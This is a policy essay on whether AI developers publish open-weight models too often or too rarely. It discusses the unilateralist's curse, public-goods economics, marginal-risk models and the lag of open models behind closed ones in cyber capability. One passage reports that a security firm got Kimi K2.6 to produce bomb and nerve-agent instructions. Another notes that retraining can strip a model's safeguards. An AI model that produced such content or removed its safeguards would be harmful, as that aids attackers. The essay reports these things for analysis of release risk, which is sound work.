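Several developers can publish a model close to the best open one. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, scores models on an index of overall capability, where eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models within six points of that, while OpenAI's gpt-oss was eleven points behind. Amazon and Mistral have since released large open models of their own. An N between four and ten therefore seems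 reasonable. With V at −1 and independent errors, that would make a harmful release 50% to 82% likely. However, nobody has measured V or the size of developers' errors for a real model.

Only a few companies could release a model as capable as the best closed ones, and so far they have chosen not to. Their number grows as others catch up. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October. Three or four companies face this decision today, but ten may soon, and by the formula one optimist among the ten would then be enough for a release.

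Governments may reduce the number of agents. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. If Chinese officials had to approve every release, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba would in effect become a single agent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws don't remove the curse in international matters, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

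### When developers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that each agent's error is independent, but AI developers read much of the same research and use some of the same tests. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a risk-management policy on 3 December 2026 that refers to categories of unacceptable danger, or red lines, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If other developers use the same framework and it leaves out an important danger, they will all overlook that danger.

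To see how this affects the curse, suppose that each agent's error has a part shared by all agents and a part unique to that agent. The table gives the probability that at least one agent starts an initiative with V = −1 when the total error has a standard deviation of 1, as before.

| Number of agents | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
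| 4 | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

If the errors are identical, all the agents have the same estimate and either all of them want to act or none does, so a group of ten is no more likely to go ahead than a single agent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the curse is weaker than with independent errors, but a group of ten is still more than three times as likely to go ahead as a single agent.

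Shared errors have a disadvantage too, because the agents no longer catch each other's mistakes. Five agents with identical errors would fail to start a good initiative with V = +1 in 16% of cases, the same rate as a single agent. Shared errors may also be biased in one direction. Suppose a popular test makes every model look one unit better than it is, and developers' other errors are independent and the same size as before. A release with V = −1 then looks neutral on average, so a lone developer publishes half the time and at least one of five does so 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of optimism as a separate problem from the curse, but the two can operate together.

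Moonshot's experience suggests how developers could share a mistake of this kind. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the company removed dangerous cyber-related data while developing a model, yet the model came within a few points of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. If several developers had relied on this precaution alone, they would all have underestimated what their models could do.

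### When developers learn from earlier releases

Developers don't all decide at once, so a company that publishes later can see how people used the earlier models, which should make its own estimate more accurate. In October 2026, for instance, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai may not have known this when it published the model, but later developers can take it into account. Experience is less useful for judging rare disasters, since a few months without one are weak evidence about something that might happen once in decades.

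A developer that compares its model with earlier ones can also repeat another developer's mistake. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that other leading open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology test that OpenAI gave it before release. The similar scores were a reason to think that gpt-oss would add little to the danger, but they were not evidence that publishing R1 and Kimi K2 had been safe.

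DeepSeek has now made such comparisons part of its rules, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones on four risks, namely cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the new model is weaker than the strongest open one, DeepSeek can publish it under its standard procedure. If it is as strong or stronger, the company must analyse it against the red lines, reduce the risks, test it without the hosted service's safeguards and obtain approval from an ethics committee. If the model reaches the level of the best closed ones, DeepSeek must also have documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

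Under these rules, the capability level at which a model is easy to release rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger one. If the most optimistic developer mistakenly decides to release a model, DeepSeek then compares the next model with it. The comparison is still sensible, because a model that is no better than an existing one usually adds less harm. The curse therefore causes most of its harm when a developer first exceeds the existing level, and a mistake at that point makes later releases easier to approve.

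The safety margin for the strongest models resembles the higher threshold that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, because both require a release to look more than barely acceptable. In their theory, though, the margin should grow with the number of other developers who could publish. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, so its margin will reflect that number only if the experts consider it.

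### Does history favour people who act alone?

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity". Someone who wants to serve the common good, and who could act without others' agreement, should become less willing to act, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They concede that history doesn't clearly support this advice, because many changes that people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most of the others with access to them presumably thought it wrong. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this implication "embarrassing".

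They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than the failures. In the 2013 paper, they add that humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science and innovation that paid off. Or past societies may have pressed people so hard to conform that the curse was a useful counterweight. People should adopt the principle now if luck is the explanation, but if the curse was offsetting excessive conformity, they should adopt it only where that excess has disappeared.

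The pressure to conform seems fairly weak among AI developers, since a bold release can win a company attention and customers. But the fear of losing subscribers, which held back developer B in the first section's example, works against the curse much as conformity once did, and could even outweigh it.

An essay in reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that group loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back far too much. Its examples of valuable dissenters include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but holds that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. It recommends arguing about specific harms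 instead of appealing to a general rule.

This exception does not apply well to open weights. Experts still disagree about how dangerous the models are, and the developers who publish them are mostly legitimate companies that consider the release beneficial. A developer also cannot withdraw a released model, whereas Semmelweis's colleagues could have gone back to their old habits if he was wrong. One reader of the essay made this point about modern technology in general, and another replied that every age has thought its own inventions exceptional. In a further comment, a reader argued that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. The same is true of ten developers who rely on one safety test. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that they form their own opinions but combine them before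 doing anything important.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of later testing will show whether it is safe. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

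His drug example helps show why weights are different. A mistake early in drug development does little damage because somebody else can stop the project later. Publishing weights is the last step, so all the checking has to happen before it. Armstrong also observes that people who study rare disasters have little data and must rely on theoretical models, which leads them to very different conclusions. Their errors are therefore large, which allows the curse to operate even when the possible harm is great.

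### When one party can block a good release

The curse works in the opposite direction if an initiative needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the dead god Baldr could return if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed, so if five parties with independent errors must all agree to an initiative with V = +1, at least one blocks it 58% of the time.

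A developer that keeps its own model closed can't veto another company's release, so this form of the curse could arise from checks on developers rather than from their separate decisions. If five reviewers each had to approve a model, they would almost never allow a release with V = −1, but they would also block most releases with V = +1. A government can also block many releases with a single decision. Since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, an overcautious ruling by the Chinese government could keep useful models from people worldwide.

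## The case that too little is released: benefits the developer cannot collect

Those who think too little is released start from cases where a developer's own interests keep a useful model closed. In the first section's example, Developer B kept its model hosted to protect its subscriptions, although society would have gained from a release.

Markets tend to supply too little of any public good because the supplier cannot charge most of the people who benefit. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so, leaving misuse aside, total welfare is highest when everyone who values the model at more than the cost of running it can use it. A developer that wants to recover its training costs has to charge more than the running cost, which prices out some of these people.

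A hypothetical model costs $1 per job to run, and three firms value the job at $8, $4 and $3. The developer earns most by charging $8, which gives it one customer and a $7 profit. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model too, and competition pushes the price down towards $1. At that price, all three firms use the model and gain $7, $3 and $2, a total of $12, while the developer loses its $7 profit. In the notation of the first section, π is −7 and B is 12, so society gains $5 as long as nobody misuses the model. That $5 comes from the two jobs that would otherwise not be done, since the first firm's $7 is only a transfer from the developer. The developer still won't publish the weights, because it would lose $7 and collect none of the $12.

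The example leaves out the cost of training. If the price falls to the cost of running the model, nobody pays to train the next one, so companies may also train too few models that they intend to publish. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in 2026 that open models did about a third of the world's AI work but took in only 4% of the revenue. It complained that the value does not flow back to the people who create it.

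### Prices and competition

Lower prices are the benefit with the most evidence. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) counted how many companies offered each model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, and competed on price and speed. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings with identical prices, which suggests Anthropic set the price for all of them.

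The European online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and reported that its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. The German software company SAP also replaced some of its most expensive models with open ones.

The effect of open models on prices in general is harder to establish. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. (Tokens are the word fragments hosts use to measure usage.) Mozilla credits open releases with most of this fall. But chips and software also improved over those years, and closed developers compete with one another, so some of the fall would have happened without open releases.

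### The OpenRouter study

Nagle and Yue also tried to put a value on open models. They combined OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025 with test scores from two evaluation services.

| Average over the period | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | about 80% | about 20% |
| Share of revenue | about 96% | about 4% |
| Price relative to open models | about 6 times | 1 |
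| Score relative to closed models on a hard science test | 100% | about 90% |

The gap in quality was also closing. In the first half of 2024, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's score on the science test, and a year later they took 13 weeks.

Many customers were paying more for a model that scored worse. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Using 14 weeks of data, Nagle and Yue searched for an open model that was cheaper than each closed model and better on a given test. When they found one, they calculated how much customers would have saved by switching. The median saving was 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for this kind of access in 2025, that is $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions gave between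 $20 billion and $48 billion.

This figure doesn't show that developers release too little. The open models in the calculation already existed, and customers were not using them. Some customers may not have known about them, while others may have had good reasons, such as the cost of adapting their software or a wish for a supplier they could hold liable. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations, and they describe the $24.8 billion as the implicit value that customers place on everything the tests and prices leave out. Much of the saving would also be a transfer, like the first firm's $7 in the example, because closed developers would lose what their customers saved.

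A less prominent calculation in the same study comes closer to measuring the value of release. Nagle and Yue estimated how much more users of open models would have paid if they had instead bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The extra cost was between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, or 1% to 3.5% of the market. It was this low partly because few people used open models and partly because closed developers also sold some cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

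Even this estimate understates the benefit, because it takes the prices of closed models as given. Without open rivals, closed developers might have charged more, including to customers who never used an open model. The estimate also leaves out what other developers learn from published models and what people build by retraining them. Nagle and Yue think these spillovers may be worth more than the savings they measured, but nobody has estimated them.

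### What one marketplace can show

OpenRouter is a good source for prices because it passes on what the hosts charge and adds a 5.5% fee. It is a weaker source for how much people use each kind of model, because it handled just under 1% of the market and its data exclude chatbot subscriptions, companies that buy directly from a developer, and everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate is conservative. People who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more willing than most to try an open one, so open models may be even less popular elsewhere. That is plausible for customers who buy hosted access, but organisations that run models themselves benefit most directly from downloadable weights, and their use does not appear in marketplace data. Nagle is affiliated with MIT and with the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models,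 though the paper discusses its limitations at length.

The market has also changed since 2025. In a 2026 snapshot, the venture investor Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. Spending has shifted much less. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but about half of the spending. Customers seem to use cheap open models for routine work and pay extra for the best closed ones for difficult jobs. If so, part of the neglect that Nagle and Yue found was only a delay in switching. Mozilla's report isn't independent confirmation, because it also relies on OpenRouter's data.

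### Running, changing and inspecting a model

Other benefits, such as privacy, come from having the model's files. Brooks, writing for AI Frontiers, points out that customers of a hosted service have to trust the provider's promise of confidentiality. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a rescue drone or a car can't always wait for a distant server to answer, and needs a model that works when the connection fails.

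People who have the model files can also adapt them. By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These counts show wide interest in experimenting, but they don't measure how many of the versions are used. Ukraine is building a national language model on Google's open Gemma, as its acting digital minister writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026).

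Supporters also expect openness to make AI safer, because outsiders can study a model's weaknesses without asking its developer. The start-up Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others examine and revise those assumptions. Supporters usually compare this to Linux, the open-source operating system, where a large community finds and repairs flaws.

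The comparison works better for finding flaws than for repairing them. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard spent a week testing Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the test the following month. Linux users want the repaired version because the flaw endangers their own computers, whereas malicious users of an AI model would rather keep the old one, as Seger and colleagues pointed out.

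### Concentration of power

Some supporters of open release worry less about price and convenience than about control. They fear that advanced AI will become necessary for work, study and government, and that its few owners will then decide who may use it and for what. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay whose author is neutral on the policy, calls an open model the only kind a user can truly own. It compares the difference between open and closed models to that between free yeomen and serfs.

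Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of today's top laboratories are thoughtful people facing hard problems. Even so, he argues, a company that controls access to frontier AI may come to see itself as the technology's governor, a role nobody gave it. Brookings warns that a handful of closed providers could also influence regulators to adopt rules that keep competitors out.

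Governments can also cut off access to a model. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* warns that a country with a single foreign supplier could lose its AI overnight because of another government's decision. In June 2026, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A downloaded copy of an open model would have kept working, although a government can still forbid companies from using it.

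Seger, who led the cautious 2023 study described earlier, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), she told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and to treat the technology as a public good. This is compatible with the study's call for caution about some models, but holding both views requires weighing the danger of releasing a particular model against the danger of leaving it with a few owners.

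Protection from concentrated power is a typical benefit that the developer cannot collect. Being able to download a model helps protect people from high prices and arbitrary terms, even if they never do it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls this a credible right to exit. OpenRouter's usage figures capture none of its value to these people, and the developer that publishes the model can't charge them for it.

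Weights alone provide only part of that protection, because somebody still has to run them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) classifies AI models as impure public goods for this reason, like a lighthouse that ships pay for through harbour dues. The Tony Blair Institute makes a similar point about countries. Huawei, for example, offers DeepSeek's models in South Africa as part of its own cloud service, so a customer there may exchange dependence on an American model for dependence on a Chinese host. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that the most powerful systems and the data centres would stay in the same few hands even if open models spread everywhere.

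### The July 2026 letter

The industry letter mentioned earlier appeared on 24 July 2026, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive replied separately.

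The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to treat distillation as generally legitimate and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower rules.

They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Besides the argument about defenders, they reply that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", which would rule out restrictions based only on forecasts.

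The letter asks for freedom to publish but doesn't commit anyone to using it. OpenAI and Google signed but keep their best models closed. If the main problem is that developers can't collect the benefits, permission alone won't solve it, since most of them already have permission. The request for public money fits the theory better, because subsidies are the standard remedy for an under-supplied public good. Many signatories would also profit from what they recommend, including Nvidia, which sells chips used to run open models. Their claims may still be true, but this interest is a reason to check them.

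### Brooks on the gap between open and closed models

Most of the letter would apply equally to open models of modest ability. Brooks goes further and argues that developers should publish frontier models too. In August 2025 he saw American companies settling on publishing only models somewhat behind the frontier, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Meta had delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns.

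He expects this practice to produce what he calls digital feudalism, in which workers and small firms have to automate their work with tools rented from a few companies. He would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce by cheaper means. He argues that judgments of risk should account for how confident people are in their estimates, as well as how likely and how bad the harm is. Other institutions can also provide safeguards alongside model developers. Banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

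Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, and that perhaps only companies with another lucrative business can afford to give frontier models away. He would also accept a duty to have outsiders test a frontier model before release, share the results with government institutes and document the decision.

His case for acting on this in 2025 depended on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The cheap attacks on Firefox described in the previous section are evidence against that claim. His rule can accommodate this evidence because it allows restrictions once there is good evidence of serious harm, but it now gives less support to his conclusion about cyber capabilities. The rule is also weak because it discounts uncertain risks, even though the true risk could be higher than the estimate as well as lower.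 It will therefore sometimes let through a disaster that nobody had enough evidence to predict.

### Which benefits need frontier weights

Whether developers release too few frontier models depends on what people would lose if developers published only smaller or older models and improved hosted access to the rest.

| Benefit | Would smaller or older open models provide it? | Would better hosted access provide it? |
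|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Yes, for work they do well enough | Partly, if several closed developers compete |
| Use offline or without delay | Yes, and small models suit this best | No |
| Privacy | Yes, for many tasks | Partly, through contracts and secure hosting |
| Adaptation to a special purpose | Often | Partly, if the provider offers retraining |
| Research on safety methods | Largely | Partly |
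| Inspection of a particular frontier model | No | Yes, if outsiders get deep enough access |
| Protection from being cut off | Yes, but with a weaker model | No |
| Shared control of the most advanced AI | No | Only if somebody other than the developer controls access |

Much of the everyday value doesn't require the newest weights. The Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's economic value to come from adapting and using models, and expects small, specialised ones to become central to many valuable tasks. Ukraine chose Gemma, which is not Google's best model. A drone can't carry the processors that a frontier model needs. Ramakrishnan argues that an open model can restrain prices without beating the closed ones, as long as it is good enough that customers could use it instead.

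Older open models do little to restrain the price of work that only the strongest models can do. On a test of long computer tasks in Mozilla's report, the best open model scored 67.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. A customer who needs the better score can't credibly threaten to switch to the open model.

Researchers can develop many safety methods on older models, but studying those models won't reveal a hidden flaw in a new one. To find it, they need access to the new model, though the access need not be public. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Researchers would then need permission to inspect a model, which matters most if the developer has something to hide. A rule giving independent researchers a right of access would solve much of this problem without giving the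 weights to criminals.

Limiting the concentration of power is the benefit that is hardest to obtain any other way. Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. For an ordinary business, that delay means going without somewhat better service for six months. It may matter far more where being first decides the outcome, as in finding security holes or designing the next generation of AI. But releasing the weights of every model now on sale would not end the leading companies' advantage, because they also have stronger models that they use only internally. To end it, they would have to release those models too, and outsiders know least about their dangers.

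## Would the capability spread anyway? The view that it depends on whom withholding delays

When a developer withholds a model's weights, some people will still get the capability by stealing the files, distilling the model, or downloading a rival's release a few months later. This suggests a third position, on which a release is excessive only to the extent that it gives people something they could not have had otherwise. The harm from a release may then range from great to almost none, depending on who would have had to wait.

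### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to misuse. They defined the marginal risk of an open model as the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older technology, such as web search. For instance, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little marginal risk when the same facts are on Wikipedia.

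Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, estimates how serious the threat is without open models, and lists the defences that already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the threat, assesses how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

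The marginal risk of open models differed between kinds of misuse. Software for finding security holes was common long before language models, and in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to find them. They judged the marginal risk low, on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. The risk was higher for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models could run on a phone, users could retrain them to depict a particular person, and there were already victims.

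The finding about software doesn't carry over to today's models, as the cheap attacks on Firefox described earlier show. Even a comparison that is correct on the day of release can go out of date, because users keep improving the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek's R1, noting that its stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards, and that users could weaken those safeguards further by retraining the model.

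Kapoor and colleagues' method leaves out the benefits of publishing, the downsides of not publishing, and dangers nobody has thought of. They did not offer it as a complete guide to release decisions.

### Commey's three groups and four policies

Commey adds the benefits and considers separately each group that a restriction might delay. In the model, a developer has already trained an AI system useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if the developer withholds the weights. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and act only if access is easy. The defenders are a large, scattered group of hospitals, small companies and volunteers who maintain software.

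The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it (a defender-first window), publish it at once with safeguards that a skilled user can remove, or publish it at once with hardly any restrictions.

Under controlled access, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time. Let s be the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain one and d the rate for defenders. (Commey writes both as λ with a subscript.) A group that has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next month, so the average wait is 1/s years for adversaries and 1/d years for defenders. In the baseline, s is 0.95 and d is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 12.5 months on average and defenders about 17. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, distillation and a rival's release, their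 rates add up.

### Who gains more access from a release

Commey first compares how long each group has the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of r, having it for ever from today is worth 1/r years of present access, and waiting for a substitute at rate s is worth

s / [r(s + r)].

With r set at 0.35, as in Commey, immediate release is worth 2.86 years to each group, while controlled access leaves the adversaries with 2.09 and the defenders with 1.90. The defenders lose more under the restriction because they are slower to find a substitute. In general, controlled access gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when s is greater than d.

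A policymaker may care more about a particular date. Suppose the capability is worth q units to a group. After t years without a release, the probability that adversaries still lack a substitute is exp(−st), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A release gives the capability to those who would still have lacked it, so the expected gain is

q × exp(−st) for adversaries and q × exp(−dt) for defenders,

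with q allowed to differ between them. The table applies this to three cases after one year. The second and third are Commey's own.

| Case | Rate for adversaries | Rate for defenders | Gain for adversaries | Gain for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries have better routes | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Defenders have better routes | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries have better routes, but the capability is worth five times as much to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

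In the first case, a spy agency needs six months on average to find a substitute and a hospital needs two years. After a year the agency probably has one, so most of what a release adds goes to the hospital. In the second case, the hospital can buy a good hosted service within eight months on average, but the isolated adversary would need five years, so a release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the hospital. The third case has the same average times as the first, but the model is so much better suited to attack that the adversary gains more from the release even though it needs the model less.

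In Commey's account, opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly a full unit from a release in all three cases, more than defenders gain in any of them. Even in the first case, a release could do more harm than good if there are many of these adversaries and they do serious damage.

### When release becomes the better policy

Commey uses a simplified model, in which harm rises in proportion to adversaries' access, to find the point at which release becomes better than controlled access. The result is easier to follow when rearranged. Let K be the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. Let N be the net value of everything else that release changes. N includes gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and a one-time deduction for copies that nobody can recall.

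Without a release, adversaries eventually find substitutes and do a share s/(s + r) of the harm K anyway. The release is responsible only for the rest, so it is the better policy if

N > K × r/(s + r).

Suppose K is 20, N is 10 and r is 0.35. Release is better if s is above 0.35, which means adversaries would take less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If N is only 5, the average would have to be under about 11 months. If N is negative, because opportunistic misuse outweighs the benefits, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If N is larger than K, release is better even if they never find one.

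N also depends on how much protection the wider public adds. Commey expects independent maintainers to cover software, languages and countries that one company's security team would miss. The more productive these maintainers are, the lower the rate at which release becomes the better policy.

A defender-first window can combine some of the advantages of both, but it gives an exclusive head start only if the selected defenders finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate m and the window lasts T years, the probability of this is

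m/(m + s) × [1 − exp(−(m + s)T)].

At Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders instead take two years on average and adversaries three months, the same window succeeds 11% of the time. A longer window would hardly help, since even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. The formula describes a single typical defender. If the chosen group protects only a few large companies, everybody else is still exposed when the window closes.

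### What the simulations found

Commey then compares the four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Because the result depends on the inputs, Commey also repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs and records which policy does best in each. A further run uses wider ranges of values.

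| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 points won | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The welfare figures have no natural unit, and all are negative because harm exceeds benefit at these settings. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the highest welfare by a narrow margin. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation.

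Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data. The 43.6% is therefore the share of the chosen input combinations in which safeguarded release wins, not the probability that it is the best policy. The results also depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide.

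The delay to sophisticated adversaries, which gives the paper its title, affects the results less than opportunistic misuse or the assumed benefits of openness. Controlled access comes out best at 25.3% of the points in the quarter where these adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and at 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness rise. Showing that a foreign spy agency would get the capability anyway therefore answers only part of the case for withholding it.

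### How far open models trail closed ones

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured but a real decision would require, including how long each group needs to find a substitute and how many attackers would act only if access were easy. The closest thing to a measurement is the lag between closed models and the open models that later match them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyberattack capability. The two ends of that range come from different tests. One test had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to some that require ten years' experience in security. On these tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and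 GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the alarms and active defenders of a well-protected company.

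In similar tests on open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But the July figure measures how long open models took to match the closed models of the past winter, not how long they will take to match the much stronger ones that followed in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's testing centre, gives an early indication. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

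Other researchers have used different tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch AI's index of cyber capability to GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, which is based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. The most recent figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had a given score and the day the weights of an open model with an equal score appeared.

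| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
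| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability of Amazon's Ergo at release | 175 days |

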